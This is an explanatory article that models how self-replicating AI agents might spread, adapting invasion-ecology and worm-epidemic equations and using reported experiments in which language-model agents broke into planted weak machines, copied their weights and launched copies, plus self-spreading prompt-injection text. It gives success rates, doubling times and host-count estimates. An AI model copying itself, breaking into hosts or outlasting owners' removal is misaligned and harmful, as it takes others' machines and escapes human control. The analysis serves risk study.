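# Modelling the Spread of AI Agents Without Geographic Distance

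## What does distance do in a spread model, and why might software not need it?

Invasion ecology studies how species spread into new territory, as the muskrat did across central Europe and the oak did northwards through Britain after the last ice age. In its mathematical models, organisms reproduce and their offspring settle some distance from the parents. Over many generations, this moves the boundary between occupied and empty ground, called the front, across the map. Almost every quantity in these models has units that include length, such as speed in kilometres per year or density per square kilometre.

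Computer programs can spread too. An AI agent is a program in which a language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) plans and carries out a task on a computer without a person directing each step. Several research groups have built agents that copy themselves from one machine to the next. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, ran one such chain of copies across rented machines on three continents. Copies that make copies form a population, so the growth half of the ecological model applies to them fairly well. The movement half fits less well, because a file crosses an ocean about as easily as it crosses a room. Working out what distance does in the ecological model helps show what a spread model for agents would need.

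### How growth and movement make a front

The standard equation dates from 1937, when Fisher and, independently, Kolmogorov, Petrovskii and Piskunov published it, hence the name Fisher-KPP. Simpson and McCue (2024), in *Fisher-KPP-type models of biological invasion*, list uses for it and its simple extensions that run from the human colonisation of continents over thousands of years down to cells filling a square millimetre or two of tissue in two days. Along a line it reads:

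∂u/∂t = D ∂²u/∂x² + r u (1 − u/K)

Here u is the population density at place x and time t. The first term on the right describes movement. Individuals wander in no preferred direction, so more of them leave a crowded place than enter it. The diffusion coefficient D measures how fast they wander, as an area per unit of time. The second term describes growth. The population grows at the rate r where there is plenty of room, and growth falls to zero as the density nears K, the highest density the land can support.

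If the population starts out concentrated in one place, the front settles to a constant speed of 2√(rD), the value that El-Hachem, McCue and Simpson (2021), in *Non-vanishing sharp-fronted travelling wave solutions of the Fisher-Kolmogorov model*, give for biologically realistic starting conditions. Skellam (1951), in *Random Dispersal in Theoretical Populations*, had reached the same speed by a shorter route that shows where the square root comes from. If the descendants of one founder wander at random for a time t, the share of them that ends up further than R from the start is e^(−R²/4Dt), which falls steeply as R grows. By then the founder has e^(rt) descendants. Skellam put the edge of the population where the share times the number equals one, so that one individual is expected to lie further out. Then R²/4Dt = rt, and R = 2√(rD) × t.

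If the growth rate r is 0.5 per year and the diffusion coefficient D is 200 square kilometres per year, the front moves at 2√(rD) = 20 kilometres a year. After ten years the founder has about 148 descendants (e⁵), and about one of them is more than 200 kilometres away. Their root-mean-square distance from the starting point is only about 90 kilometres. The front therefore depends on the few individuals that go unusually far and then breed there.

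Real muskrats fall in this range. People brought them to the Prague area in 1905, and Sharov (1995), in *12.2. Diffusion Models*, gives them growth rates of 0.2 to 1.1 per year and diffusion coefficients of 51 to 230 square kilometres per year. From these values, the formula predicts speeds of 6.4 to 31.8 kilometres per year, while the observed speeds were 0.9 to 25.4. Sharov considers the match good, and it is at the fast end, but the slowest observed speed is about a seventh of the lowest predicted speed. That may only mean that some of the ground was poor, but it is a reason to treat 2√(rD) as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

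Because distance limits the spread to a constant speed, total numbers grow with the square of time instead of exponentially. In the example, the species occupies a disc 200 kilometres in radius after ten years and 400 kilometres after twenty, so its territory grows fourfold in the second decade. A population with the same r and unlimited room within reach would grow 148-fold in the same decade.

D summarises movement in a single number. The dispersal kernel describes it more fully, giving the probability that an offspring settles at each distance from its parent. Skellam used the kernel's average width to study how the oak returned to the north of Britain after the ice. In 1899 the botanist Clement Reid had pointed out that the oak had to travel some six hundred miles, which would take something like a million years without outside help. Even with generous assumptions of 300 generations and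 nine million mature daughters per tree, Skellam found that daughter trees must have stood at least half a mile from their parents (again as a root mean square). Since acorns do not fall that far from the tree, he concluded that animals such as rooks must have carried them, unless pockets of oak had survived the ice in favourable valleys. He also calculated that a wingless ground beetle wandering without rest for six months has less than an 8 in a million chance of finishing more than a mile from where it began. For species like these, rare trips on a gale or a bird's muddy foot determine the long-run speed of spread, and if the kernel includes enough very long jumps, the front keeps accelerating.

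Even with well-behaved movement, 2√(rD) is only the minimum speed. Simpson and McCue analyse populations that start out thinning slowly with distance, with a few individuals far ahead of the rest, and these advance faster than the formula gives. Where the first few individuals start can therefore matter as much as how they move.

### The four jobs of distance

Distance has four effects in this model. It delays arrival, limits how many sites one individual can reach, leaves empty ground ahead of a full interior, and makes barriers effective. These effects may come from travel time, the resources used in travel, death on the way or limited contact. Software could easily lack one of these and keep another, so it helps to consider each separately.

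One effect of distance in a spread model is delay. In the example, a site 200 kilometres from the founder stays empty for ten years, and very little of that is travel time in the ordinary sense. (Taken literally, the Fisher-KPP equation puts a trace of the population everywhere at once, because its front has no sharp edge. El-Hachem and colleagues count the missing edge among the model's limitations.) Most of the ten years goes into a series of short moves, with breeding in between to make up for the individuals that went the wrong way. The delay is the time per step multiplied by the number of steps, so anything that makes each step slow or makes many steps necessary would produce a delay, even without geographic distance.

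Distance limits spread only by limiting which sites animals can reach. With D = 200, an animal gets about 28 kilometres from home in a year, so its young compete for sites within a circle of about 2,500 square kilometres, and the size of the continent beyond doesn't affect them.

When individuals can reach only nearby sites, a spreading population fills the area behind its front while the ground ahead is still empty. Nearly all offspring behind the front land on occupied sites, so the population grows only at its edge. Individuals behind the front run out of sites they can reach long before the whole habitat is full. This pattern does not depend on how hard travel is or on deaths. If every individual could reach every site, the whole habitat would fill evenly, and a farmer would not be warned by seeing the next valley invaded first.

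A barrier can hold back a spreading population by killing the animals that enter it. Skellam worked out how density falls when a population spreads into ground where it cannot sustain itself. If the animals there die at a net rate δ, their density falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) for every √(D/δ) of depth. With D = 200 and δ = 0.5 per year, that length is 20 kilometres, so a hundred kilometres of bad ground cuts the density to less than one per cent of its value at the edge. A belt that killed nothing would only delay the spread. The same reasoning gives a minimum size for a refuge. A strip of good habitat between two lethal zones must be at least π√(D/r) wide, about 63 kilometres in the example, or animals leave it faster than births replace them. A barrier can also work without killing anything in transit if the next site is out of reach. Farmers rely on this when they rotate crops to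 starve a pest. According to the lecture notes *12.1. Random walk*, successive fields of the same crop must lie further apart than the pest migrates.

That leaves the burden of travel, which the equation has no term for. It shows up instead as a smaller growth rate, r, because an animal that spends its energy on walking has fewer young, and a plant whose seeds mostly land in the sea has fewer seedlings. For species that live along a coast or a river bank, Skellam explicitly reduced the growth rate to account for individuals lost inland, and the growth law kept almost the same form. Any burden or risk that falls equally on every move can go into the growth rate, so a model needs a map only for those that differ from place to place.

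Even in ecology, kilometres are partly a stand-in for ease of travel. *Fisher-KPP propagation in the presence of a line* (Berestycki, Roquejoffre and Rossi, 2013) adds to the plane a single line along which organisms diffuse at a different rate, as they might along a road. Under conditions that depend on the ratio of the two diffusion rates, any drift along the line and growth there, the invasion as a whole moves faster than 2√(rD). The line changes how easily organisms cover some distances without changing the distances themselves.

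### What spreads when an AI agent copies itself

A language model is stored as a file of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, whose values are set during training. The file can take up from a few gigabytes to over a terabyte. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference. The computer loads the weights into memory and does a great deal of arithmetic with them for every token, or word fragment, it produces. This requires enough memory to hold the weights and processors fast enough to make the result useful, usually graphics processors (GPUs) for larger models.

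On its own, a model only turns text into more text. A developer makes it into an agent by adding a program that passes the model's output to the computer as commands, feeds the results back and repeats. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) call this program scaffolding in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. A host is a computer on which a copy of the agent could run, and a copy is one running instance. Pan and colleagues count an agent as having replicated only if the new copy runs, has the same functions as the original, and survives if the original stops.

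Agents that carry their own weights can meet that standard. In Air and colleagues' experiments with open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download), each copy held the full weights and did its own inference, so it needed nothing from outside after the transfer. In a minority of runs, the agent fetched the weights from a public download site instead of from its parent, which is a departure from biology, where offspring get their genomes from their parents. The RepliBench test suite, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides the process into four tasks that such an agent must manage: obtain resources, get the weights out, run them on new hardware, and persist there.

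A host needs powerful hardware to run larger models. Air and colleagues ran a model of 122 billion parameters on two 80-gigabyte H100 data-centre GPUs, and models of 27 and 35 billion parameters on a single 80-gigabyte A100. Pan and colleagues recorded successful self-copying with models as small as 14 billion parameters, which fit on a personal computer, though their agents already had access to the machine they copied themselves to.

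Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested cheaper hardware. In their tests at the AI company Anthropic, a 9-billion-parameter model got inference running on 8 of 9 types of hardware, but inference on cheap devices can be very slow. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the same team spread a 26-billion-parameter model over 15 television boxes costing about $55 each and got a combined 0.39 tokens per second, or one word fragment every two and a half seconds. Models that fit on such devices could not yet carry out the whole replication sequence on their own. Zhou and Freeman extrapolate that small models will reach the necessary level by the end of 2026 if they improve at their historical rate. In AFP's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading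 Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), the computer scientist Varun Chandrasekaran cautions that nobody has independently verified the work.

Another kind of spreader copies only a small program, not the model's weights. The program sends questions to a model running elsewhere and acts on the answers. Almost any networked device can hold the program, but it is useless without a connection to a working model. If the model belongs to a commercial provider, the whole population depends on that provider. Pan and colleagues excluded such models from their tests because the agent and its replica would both stop if the company shut down the server.

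Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a mixture of the two. On an isolated test network of 33 machines, hosts with a GPU ran the model, and weaker devices ran only the agent program and queried a GPU host. Over 15 runs of seven days each, the agent copied itself to an average of 20.4 of the 33 machines. The researchers had given every machine a common weakness, so this share is a poor guide to an ordinary network. The network has two classes of site, and the weaker devices are habitable only while some GPU host answers them.

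Instructions can also spread as plain text, when an agent reads a message that tells it to pass the message on and sends it to another agent, which does the same. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack of this type. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that OpenAI also found self-copying instructions in simulated environments and observed no effect outside the simulation. The text carries no model with it, so it depends on its host much as a virus depends on a cell. It needs a host where somebody else has already installed an agent that can read and send messages, and where the owner pays for the inference. Air and colleagues treat self-spreading text as a separate threat from models that copy themselves. The distinction is essential for counting hosts, because a powerful GPU server with no agent on it is well suited to an agent that carries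 its own weights but unusable for a piece of text.

The differences also affect r, because growth requires offspring that can themselves reproduce. Claude and GPT models, which their makers offer only over the internet, cannot copy their own weights. When Air and colleagues tested them, the agents therefore installed a Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the target machine. Claude Opus 4.6 did this successfully in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse the task. When the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model it installed did the copying, the success rate was 19%. The 81% rate should not be used as the population's birth rate, because it applies only to the first generation, after which the less capable Qwen model does the copying.

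### What could take distance's place

The front-speed formula, 2√(rD), has no sensible value for a computer network. A signal in glass fibre gets halfway round the Earth in about a tenth of a second, far less than the time an agent needs to set up a new copy. D is therefore effectively infinite, and so is 2√(rD). This means there is no front, rather than a very fast one, because every place is equally near.

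Without distance, a spread model could be reduced to growth alone. Palisade Research, the group behind Air and colleagues' experiments, built a public simulator on roughly that basis. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, it uses the measured copying times and success rates, chains of copies, and an unlimited supply of targets. In the simulation, Claude Opus produced 13,000 replicas within twelve hours. If it started from a single copy, the population doubled about every 53 minutes. Another twelve hours at that pace would give some 170 million copies, and twelve more about two trillion, far more than the number of computers in the world. The simulation also seems to assume that every copy is as skilled as Opus, but the copies in the experiments were Qwen models, which were less skilled. Zhou and Freeman, considering small models on cheap devices,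 expect a doubling time of days. Neither estimate uses distance, and their doubling times differ by a factor of fifty or more.

So something other than distance must slow the spread and eventually stop it, and the four jobs are a guide to what that could be. Arrival can still be late, because a copy has to find a machine, get into it, move the weights over a connection of limited capacity and start the model. Reach can still be narrow, because a copy can only go where a password, an account, a software flaw or a willing person lets it in. Many suitable machines may stand empty because no existing copy has a way into them, and a well-kept network boundary would block copies as a hundred kilometres of bad ground blocks a spreading population. Deaths occur when owners find copies and shut them down. The analogy doesn't show how strong each of these effects is, or whether together they produce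 anything like a full interior with empty ground ahead of it, or just exponential growth with a smaller r.

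## What does the model look like once distance is removed?

Without its movement term, the Fisher-KPP equation describes a population that grows towards a ceiling. This is enough for a first model of how AI agents spread, once the terms refer to computers instead of land. The ceiling, H, is the number of usable hosts, meaning computers that are powerful enough to run the agent and have an access route (a software flaw, a password, a paid account or a willing person). The population, I, is the number of hosts running a copy of the agent.

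Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model agent populations in a similar way. They count a system only once it is active and can help add others, so copied weights that nobody has started are not counted in I.

### Births, deaths and a ceiling

Suppose first that free hosts are plentiful. Each copy places b new copies an hour, so I copies place bI an hour. If b is 0.5, a copy takes two hours on average to place another.

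In a well-mixed model, every copy can reach every host equally easily, so a share I/H of the copies' attempts to spread lands on occupied hosts. Only the remaining 1 − I/H can produce a new copy, which reduces births from bI to bI(1 − I/H).

Copies also disappear. Owners find them and shut them down, accounts run out of money, and hardware fails. If a share m of the copies disappears each hour, the population loses mI an hour. Births minus deaths gives the whole model:

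dI/dt = b I (1 − I/H) − m I

While I is much smaller than H, the bracket is close to 1 and the right-hand side is approximately (b − m)I. The population grows if b exceeds m and shrinks if b is less than m. A copy survives for 1/m hours on average and places b/m new copies in that time. Epidemiologists call this ratio R₀, and the population grows only if it exceeds 1.

If b does exceed m, growth stops when births have fallen to the level of deaths. Then b(1 − I/H) = m, which gives a long-run size of

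I = H(1 − m/b)

With 10,000 hosts, b = 0.5 and m = 0.1, the population levels off at 8,000 copies. The set of 2,000 empty hosts keeps changing, because owners clear some hosts while copies retake others. A removal rate of 0.4 would leave 2,000 copies, and a rate of 0.5 would leave none.

The number of copies grows from one along an S-shaped logistic curve, with growth rate r = b − m and ceiling K = H(1 − m/b). It reaches half the ceiling after ln(K − 1)/r hours, about 22 hours in the example. Because this time depends on the ceiling only logarithmically, a much higher ceiling takes only a little longer to reach, as long as b stays the same.

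When b > m, the population grows on average, but a line that starts with one copy can still die out by chance. If births and removals happen at random, the probability that it dies out early is m/b, which is one in five for b = 0.5 and m = 0.1. With ten founders, all ten lines would die out about once in ten million tries. Once there are more than a few copies, chance matters much less than the two rates.

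Crawley and Tanaka's basic equation has the same births and deaths but no upper limit on the population. In their notation, each attempt succeeds with probability q and, if it succeeds, adds κ members to the population, while a fraction μ of the members disappears in the time an attempt takes. The population grows only if q is above μ/κ, which is the same condition as b > m. They say that they ignore scarcity, and suggest letting κ fall as the population grows if hosts run short. The factor (1 − I/H) is the simplest way to do that. Their main interest is in agents that help one another, so that success becomes likelier as numbers rise. Then b depends on I, and a small population can die out where a large one with equally capable members would grow.

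### Hosts as patches

Ecologists have used this equation since 1969, when Richard Levins wrote it down for insect pests that live scattered over many fields. He ignored how many insects each field held and asked only whether it was occupied. Ecologists call models of this kind, which leave out what happens inside each patch of habitat, patch-occupancy models. Levins's version also left out where the patches lie. If p is the occupied share of the patches, c the rate at which occupied patches colonise empty ones and e the rate at which local populations die out, Levins's equation reads

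dp/dt = c p (1 − p) − e p

Dividing the agent equation by H and writing p for I/H gives the Levins metapopulation model, with b in place of c and m in place of e. Amarasekare (1998), in *Allee Effects in Metapopulation Dynamics*, points out that this model is equivalent to the logistic equation.

Ovaskainen and Hanski (2003), in *Extinction threshold in metapopulation models*, describe Levins's landscape as infinitely many identical and equally connected patches, and call such assumptions "blatantly unrealistic" for real habitats. A butterfly reaches the next meadow far more easily than one thirty kilometres away. Equal connection is a much less unrealistic assumption for computers on an open network, but identical patches are just as unrealistic as they are for habitats, because the computers range from rented GPU servers to television boxes.

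Ovaskainen and Hanski also note that the simplest model of a disease from which people recover without becoming immune has the same form. *AgentWorm* uses that version to project how self-spreading text might move through 40,000 instances of OpenClaw, an agent program. Each infected instance contacts five others per cycle, and owners clean up 5% of infections per cycle. The ratio b/m is then between 21 and 32, depending on the language model, which puts the long-run level at 95 to 97% of all instances. These figures depend on the well-mixed assumption. If real agents mostly exchange messages with the same few partners, many of the five contacts would reach instances that already carry the text.

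Levins's equation becomes more interesting when habitat disappears. In 1987 Russell Lande supposed that only a share h of the patches is suitable, while migrants go on arriving at the unsuitable ones, where they are lost. The colonisation rate falls from c to ch:

dp/dt = c h p (1 − p) − e p

Here p is the occupied share of the suitable patches. It settles at 1 − e/(ch), which is above zero only if h > e/c. A species with e/c = 0.2 dies out once fewer than a fifth of the patches are suitable, even though some habitat remains.

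Sean Nee and Robert May used the same threshold in a model of competing species in 1992. In *Extinction thresholds*, Bascompte (2003) writes it in terms of D, the share of patches destroyed, and the species goes extinct when D reaches 1 − e/c. That is also the share of patches the species occupied before any destruction, so a species found in 80% of its patches would go extinct once 80% of them were destroyed. Ecologists call this the Levins rule, and it is appealing because it doesn't require measuring c or e. Bascompte compares this to vaccination, which can end a disease without reaching everyone.

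Lande's threshold exists only because migrants keep landing on ruined patches, so the rule would be useful for computers only if copies had to search for hosts blindly. Repairing a flaw removes hosts from H, as ruining patches does, but a copy that already knows which machines it can enter doesn't waste attempts on the others. Removing half the hosts would then halve the final population and leave b unchanged, so there would be no threshold to fall below.

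### Known targets and blind search

The placement rate therefore takes two forms. Let p now stand for the probability that an attempt on a usable host ends in a working copy. If a copy has its targets in hand, it makes one attempt per cycle time T, the time it needs to find a host, enter it, move the weights and start the new copy. Then

b = p/T

If a copy has no idea where the hosts are, it tries addresses at random. Say that it makes s tries an hour over Ω addresses, of which H belong to usable hosts. A share H/Ω of the tries lands on a usable host and a share p of those succeeds, so

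b = s p H/Ω

*An Information-Theoretical View of Network-Aware Malware Attacks* (2008) derives this rate for worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, with p equal to 1. The host density, H/Ω, has much the same effect as distance, because a copy has to try many useless addresses between one host and the next. If half the hosts vanish, b halves and the population takes twice as long to double. Halving the search rate s has the same effect. According to *Limiting Self-Propagating Malware Based on Connection Failure Behavior through Hyper-Compact Estimators* (2016), the time a worm needs to reach a given share of the vulnerable machines is inversely proportional to the rate at which each infected machine tries addresses, so capping that rate gives administrators time to react.

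Putting the search formula into the condition b > m gives

H/Ω > m/(s p)

This is Lande's threshold, with host density in place of h and sp in place of c. Below a certain density, copies disappear faster than they find new hosts, however long they have been spreading.

The two forms of b are limiting cases of b = p/T, where T is the average time a copy takes to find a usable host, Ω/(sH) hours, plus the time it takes to set itself up there. When hosts are common, set-up takes up most of T, so b hardly depends on H. When hosts are rare, the search takes up most of T, so b is proportional to H.

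### Code Red, 2001

In July 2001, a worm called Code Red spread among web servers that ran Microsoft software. Its spread was a large unplanned test of the search formula. The worm used no AI, and each copy tried internet addresses at random. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted a logistic curve to the outbreak. They assumed a fixed number of vulnerable servers, no repairs during the outbreak, and a constant rate K at which each infected server infected others while uninfected ones were plentiful. K is the same as b, and m is zero.

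The first version of the worm, seen on 13 July, had a fault in its random number generator that made every copy go through the same hundred sequences of addresses. New copies mostly repeated addresses that older ones had tried, rather like a population spreading within the already occupied area behind an invasion front. The worm therefore spread linearly and never infected many machines.

A corrected version appeared on 19 July and spread exponentially at first. Staniford and colleagues fitted the model to the number of probes per hour arriving at one organisation, the Chemical Abstracts Service. That number rises and falls with the total number of infected machines, since each copy is equally likely to probe any given site. The best fit had K = 1.8 per hour, so the infected population initially doubled about every 23 minutes. On the fitted curve, it grew from 10% to 90% of the vulnerable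 servers in roughly two and a half hours. Growth had levelled off some hours before midnight Universal Time, when the worm was designed to stop spreading.

The search formula gives the same rate. *Characterizing Internet Worm Infection Structure* (2010) simulates Code Red with 360,000 vulnerable hosts and 358 tries per minute per copy. If the tries are spread evenly over the 4.3 billion addresses possible at the time, and every try on a vulnerable host succeeds, then b = 1.8 per hour. However, the 358 may itself have been derived from the growth curve, which makes the agreement less impressive.

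The worm's return is better evidence. Machines with wrong clocks kept it alive, and it began spreading again on 1 August with the same code, so s and p are unlikely to have changed much. The best fit for K was now 0.7. Staniford and colleagues concluded that the number of vulnerable servers had fallen to a little under 40% of its earlier level because owners had been repairing them. Having fewer hosts had lowered the growth rate, as the formula predicts.

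They also remark that the time taken depends only on K, not on the number of machines. This holds for a given K, but in a random search K itself depends on the number of machines, so the time does too.

Code Red also shows what Lande's threshold might look like on a network. The Levins rule applies here because the worm searches at random. With its search rate and a hypothetical removal rate of a tenth of all copies per hour, the worm would need at least about 20,000 vulnerable servers to persist. If 360,000 servers were vulnerable at first, owners would have to repair about 94% of them to end the outbreak, the same share that the worm would occupy at equilibrium before any repairs.

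A simple formula like this one fails when copies search unevenly or interfere with each other. Code Red II, an August 2001 worm unrelated to the original Code Red, favoured addresses near its own, and Staniford and colleagues considered it much harder to model. For Slammer, in 2003, s was not constant because its copies soon competed for network capacity.

### Measured success rates for agents

An agent takes far longer than Code Red to set up a copy, and it fails more often. The best measurements of both come from experiments by Air and colleagues at Palisade Research. These experiments measured p and T only for known targets, because each agent was told which machine to enter.

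The main experiment used two isolated containers on a GPU server, one holding the agent and the other a small web application with a weakness the researchers had planted. The agent had to break in, copy over a model with everything needed to run it, and start it. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered questions, even if it could not make further copies. Air and colleagues ran more than 1,000 trials, varying the prompt, the type of weakness and the set-up. They left refusals out of the success rates, so each rate measures how often a model succeeded when it tried.

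The table below gives the rates from the first target and the growth each would imply. The last two columns are calculated rather than measured, and assume one founder, 45-minute attempts, unlimited known targets, no removals, and copies exactly as capable as the founder.

| Model | Working copies / runs without refusal | Success rate | Doubling time | Copies after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
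| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 | 81% | 53 minutes | about 13,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 | 33% | 1.8 hours | 100 |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 16 of 48 | 33% | 1.8 hours | 100 |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion | 9 of 47 | 19% | 3 hours | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 37 | 16% | 3.5 hours | 11 |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion | 4 of 31 | 13% | 4.3 hours | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 36 | 6% | 9.6 hours | 2 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3.5, 35 billion | 0 of 157 | 0% | never | 1 |

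Small differences in skill lead to very large differences in the number of agents, because the success rate is part of an exponent. Success rates are also rising quickly, from 6% for Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Opus 4.6, released nine months later in February 2026.

The commercial models installed copies of Qwen, so their rows show what would happen if those copies were as skilled as the models that installed them. Counting refusals as failed attempts would lower the figures in several other rows. The 122-billion-parameter model refused in 77 of its 124 runs on the first target, so its success rate would drop from 19% to 7%.

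Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could make another copy. They saved the state of a machine that an agent had taken over, started it up as the attacker against a second target, then repeated this for a third. With the 122-billion-parameter model, the success rate fell from 19% at the first step to 9% at the second (10 of 114 runs) and 6% at the third (6 of 94).

This doesn't necessarily mean that offspring get weaker with each generation, because each step also had a different target with a different weakness. Air and colleagues believe that the copies mostly kept their abilities. The results partly support this, since agents got into the machine in 94% and 96% of the later runs, against 64% of the first. Most of the failures came afterwards, while agents were moving the model and starting it. Air and colleagues attribute such failures mainly to agents running out of room in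 their working memory and to transfers timing out. Better scaffolding could probably fix some of that, so the later rates may depend more on the software around the model than on any abilities lost between generations.

In most of these runs, the researchers' software launched each new generation. When copies had to start the next agent themselves, the 122-billion-parameter model succeeded in 2 of 32 runs and the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 in 1 of 16, about 6% each. These are arguably the most relevant rates for a population model, though three successes are very little evidence.

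Each copy took between 30 and 60 minutes to make. A chain of copies that Air and colleagues ran on rented machines fits that range. They started the 27-billion-parameter model once, on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made one in Finland, and the copy in Finland made one in India. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, about 54 minutes each, and crossing an ocean made no obvious difference. At a success rate of 33%, three hops in a row would succeed about once in 27 tries, so this run is better evidence of how long a hop takes than of how often one works.

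Experts dispute how far these rates apply to ordinary networks. Each target had one simple weakness, none of the usual defences, and login details stored where an agent could find them. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less success in a company with even moderate monitoring. Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, argues in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that a full language model is much harder to copy than a small worm. The 122-billion-parameter model is about 119 gigabytes, and outside experts told Live Science that moving that much data through a monitored network would look suspicious.

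Air and colleagues accept most of this. They think finding reachable, vulnerable GPU servers would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they did not test this step. However, they also did not tune their software to any model, and the newest commercial model they tested dates from March 2026. The measured success rates are therefore too high for well-defended machines and may already be too low for the best current agents.

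### The simulator with a ceiling

According to The Decoder, the Palisade researchers present their simulator's 13,000 copies in twelve hours as an upper limit. Simple compounding gives about the same number. If every copy makes one attempt every 45 minutes and 81% succeed, the population multiplies by 1.81 each round. Twelve hours contain 16 rounds, and 1.81 to the power of 16 is about 13,300.

As a continuous rate, this growth is 0.79 per hour, which gives the doubling time of 53 minutes. The formula b = p/T would give 1.08, which is too high because it lets a new copy produce offspring at once, while in the simulation each copy has to finish a full round first. The exact rate for populations that grow in rounds is ln(1 + p)/T, and *AgentWorm* makes the same correction. For success rates below about 20%, the two formulas differ by less than 10%.

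The bigger problem remains that the copies were Qwen models, not Opus. If one Opus agent kept installing Qwen copies at its own rate of 81%, and those copies reproduced at the 19% that the Qwen model managed itself, there would be about 65 copies after twelve hours. If they reproduced at the 9% from the second hop instead, there would be about 27. This is still growth, but an administrator could list the machines by hand.

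The error also grows with the population. *Characterizing Internet Worm Infection Structure* finds that the average number of steps between an infected machine and the first one rises roughly with the logarithm of the total number infected. In a population of 13,000 that grows by these rules, a typical copy is seven to nine generations from the founder, but nobody has tested agents past the third generation.

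Still, the fast rate is useful for seeing what a ceiling does. With a growth rate of 0.79 per hour, one founder, known targets and no removals, a pool of 1,000 hosts is half full after about 8.7 hours and a pool of 1,000,000 after about 17.5 hours. Each further factor of a thousand adds another 8.7 hours. The number of hosts determines how large the population gets but has very little effect on when it gets there. The last stage, from 1% full to half full, takes the same time in both pools, a little under six hours.

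This changes if copies have to search for hosts. Suppose an agent has Opus's success rate and a set-up time of 50 minutes, and tries random internet addresses as fast as Code Red did, about 21,000 an hour. With a million usable hosts, it finds one every 12 minutes on average, and the pool is half full within a day or so. With 1,000 usable hosts, it needs 200 hours on average to find one, and the pool takes about ten weeks to become half full. If owners of those 1,000 hosts found and removed copies within ten days on average, the number of copies would not grow.

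The search rate is the least certain number in this comparison. An agent that reasons about every address would try addresses far more slowly than Code Red did, but an agent that knew which parts of the network held GPU servers would need far fewer tries to find one. At Code Red's rate, a copy spends as long looking for a host as setting up on one when there are about 240,000 hosts. Well above that number, extra hosts add to the final population but barely speed up the spread. Well below it, doubling the number of hosts also nearly doubles the speed.

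## How many machines could host an agent?

The examples above used round numbers for H, such as 10,000 or a million usable hosts. To estimate H for a real type of machine, start with N, the number of such machines in the world, and multiply it by three shares:

H = N × (share powerful enough) × (share with an access route) × (share with capacity to spare)

Suppose there are 10 million gaming PCs, 20% of them have a good enough graphics card, copies can get into 1% of those, and half of those sit idle long enough to be useful. Then H is 10,000. The share that copies can get into is the hardest to estimate, because it depends on the agent's skill as well as on the machines. If that share could be ten times higher or lower, H could be anywhere from 1,000 to 100,000.

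The effect of a hundredfold difference in H depends on how copies find hosts. If copies know their targets, it shifts the timing by only a few hours at the growth rate in Palisade's simulator. If they search blindly and hosts are rare, it changes the growth rate about a hundredfold.

### Memory and speed

Counting devices is misleading because some can host an agent much better than others. Memory determines whether a machine can run a given model at all. Each parameter takes between half a byte and two bytes, depending on how coarsely the developer rounds it. At half a byte, a model with 9 billion parameters takes up 4.5 gigabytes, one with 26 billion takes 13, and one with 122 billion takes 61. The model also needs some memory for the text it is working on. A good phone can therefore barely hold the smallest of these models, and a gaming card with 16 or 24 gigabytes can hold the 26-billion-parameter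 model. The largest needs data-centre hardware or several cards.

A host's speed determines how much it contributes to growth. To produce each token, a processor has to read the model's active weights from memory, so memory speed usually determines how fast the model runs. The SXM (server-module) version of Nvidia's H100 reads about 3.4 terabytes a second, an RTX 4090 gaming card about 1, and a good phone less than 0.1.

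### Rough counts by type of host

The table gives rough sizes for N, along with the largest model that one machine can usefully hold.

| Type of host | Machines in the world | Largest model | Main doubt about H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre accelerators | millions of chips | over 100 billion parameters on one or two chips | how many have an access route |
| Rented cloud machines | some of the same chips | the same | who pays |
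| Gaming cards with 16 GB or more | probably over 10 million | 20 to 30 billion | access, and how often they are idle |
| Phones | billions | under 10 billion | access, battery and heat |
| Cheap television boxes and similar devices | at least 1.8 million in one botnet | a few billion | memory, and how long a copy lasts |

Only the last count is a measurement. The others are order-of-magnitude estimates, and they count hardware rather than usable hosts. Probably only a small fraction of phones could host an agent, because phone operating systems isolate programs from each other and an owner would soon notice a hot phone with a flat battery.

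The measured figure is for Kimwolf, a botnet, or network of hijacked devices under somebody's control. *Kimwolf Botnet Hijacks 1.8 Million Android TVs, Launches Large-Scale DDoS Attacks* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports that researchers at the Chinese security group XLab estimated the botnet's size after taking over one of the internet addresses that controlled it. They found at least 1.8 million infected televisions, set-top boxes and tablets. *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026) puts the total at more than two million.

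In the model, this is a value of I, so it is a minimum for H. If Kimwolf occupied 80% of its usable hosts, it would have had about 2.25 million usable hosts. But Kimwolf is an ordinary program that fits on almost any device, and a device that can host it may still be far too weak to host an agent that carries its own weights.

Nearly all data-centre chips, by contrast, are powerful enough to host an agent. Air and colleagues got a 27-billion-parameter model to copy itself on a single A100. It is unclear, however, how many of these chips a copy could get into. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's experiments did not show agents copying themselves through commercial data centres, although the company warned that future systems might.

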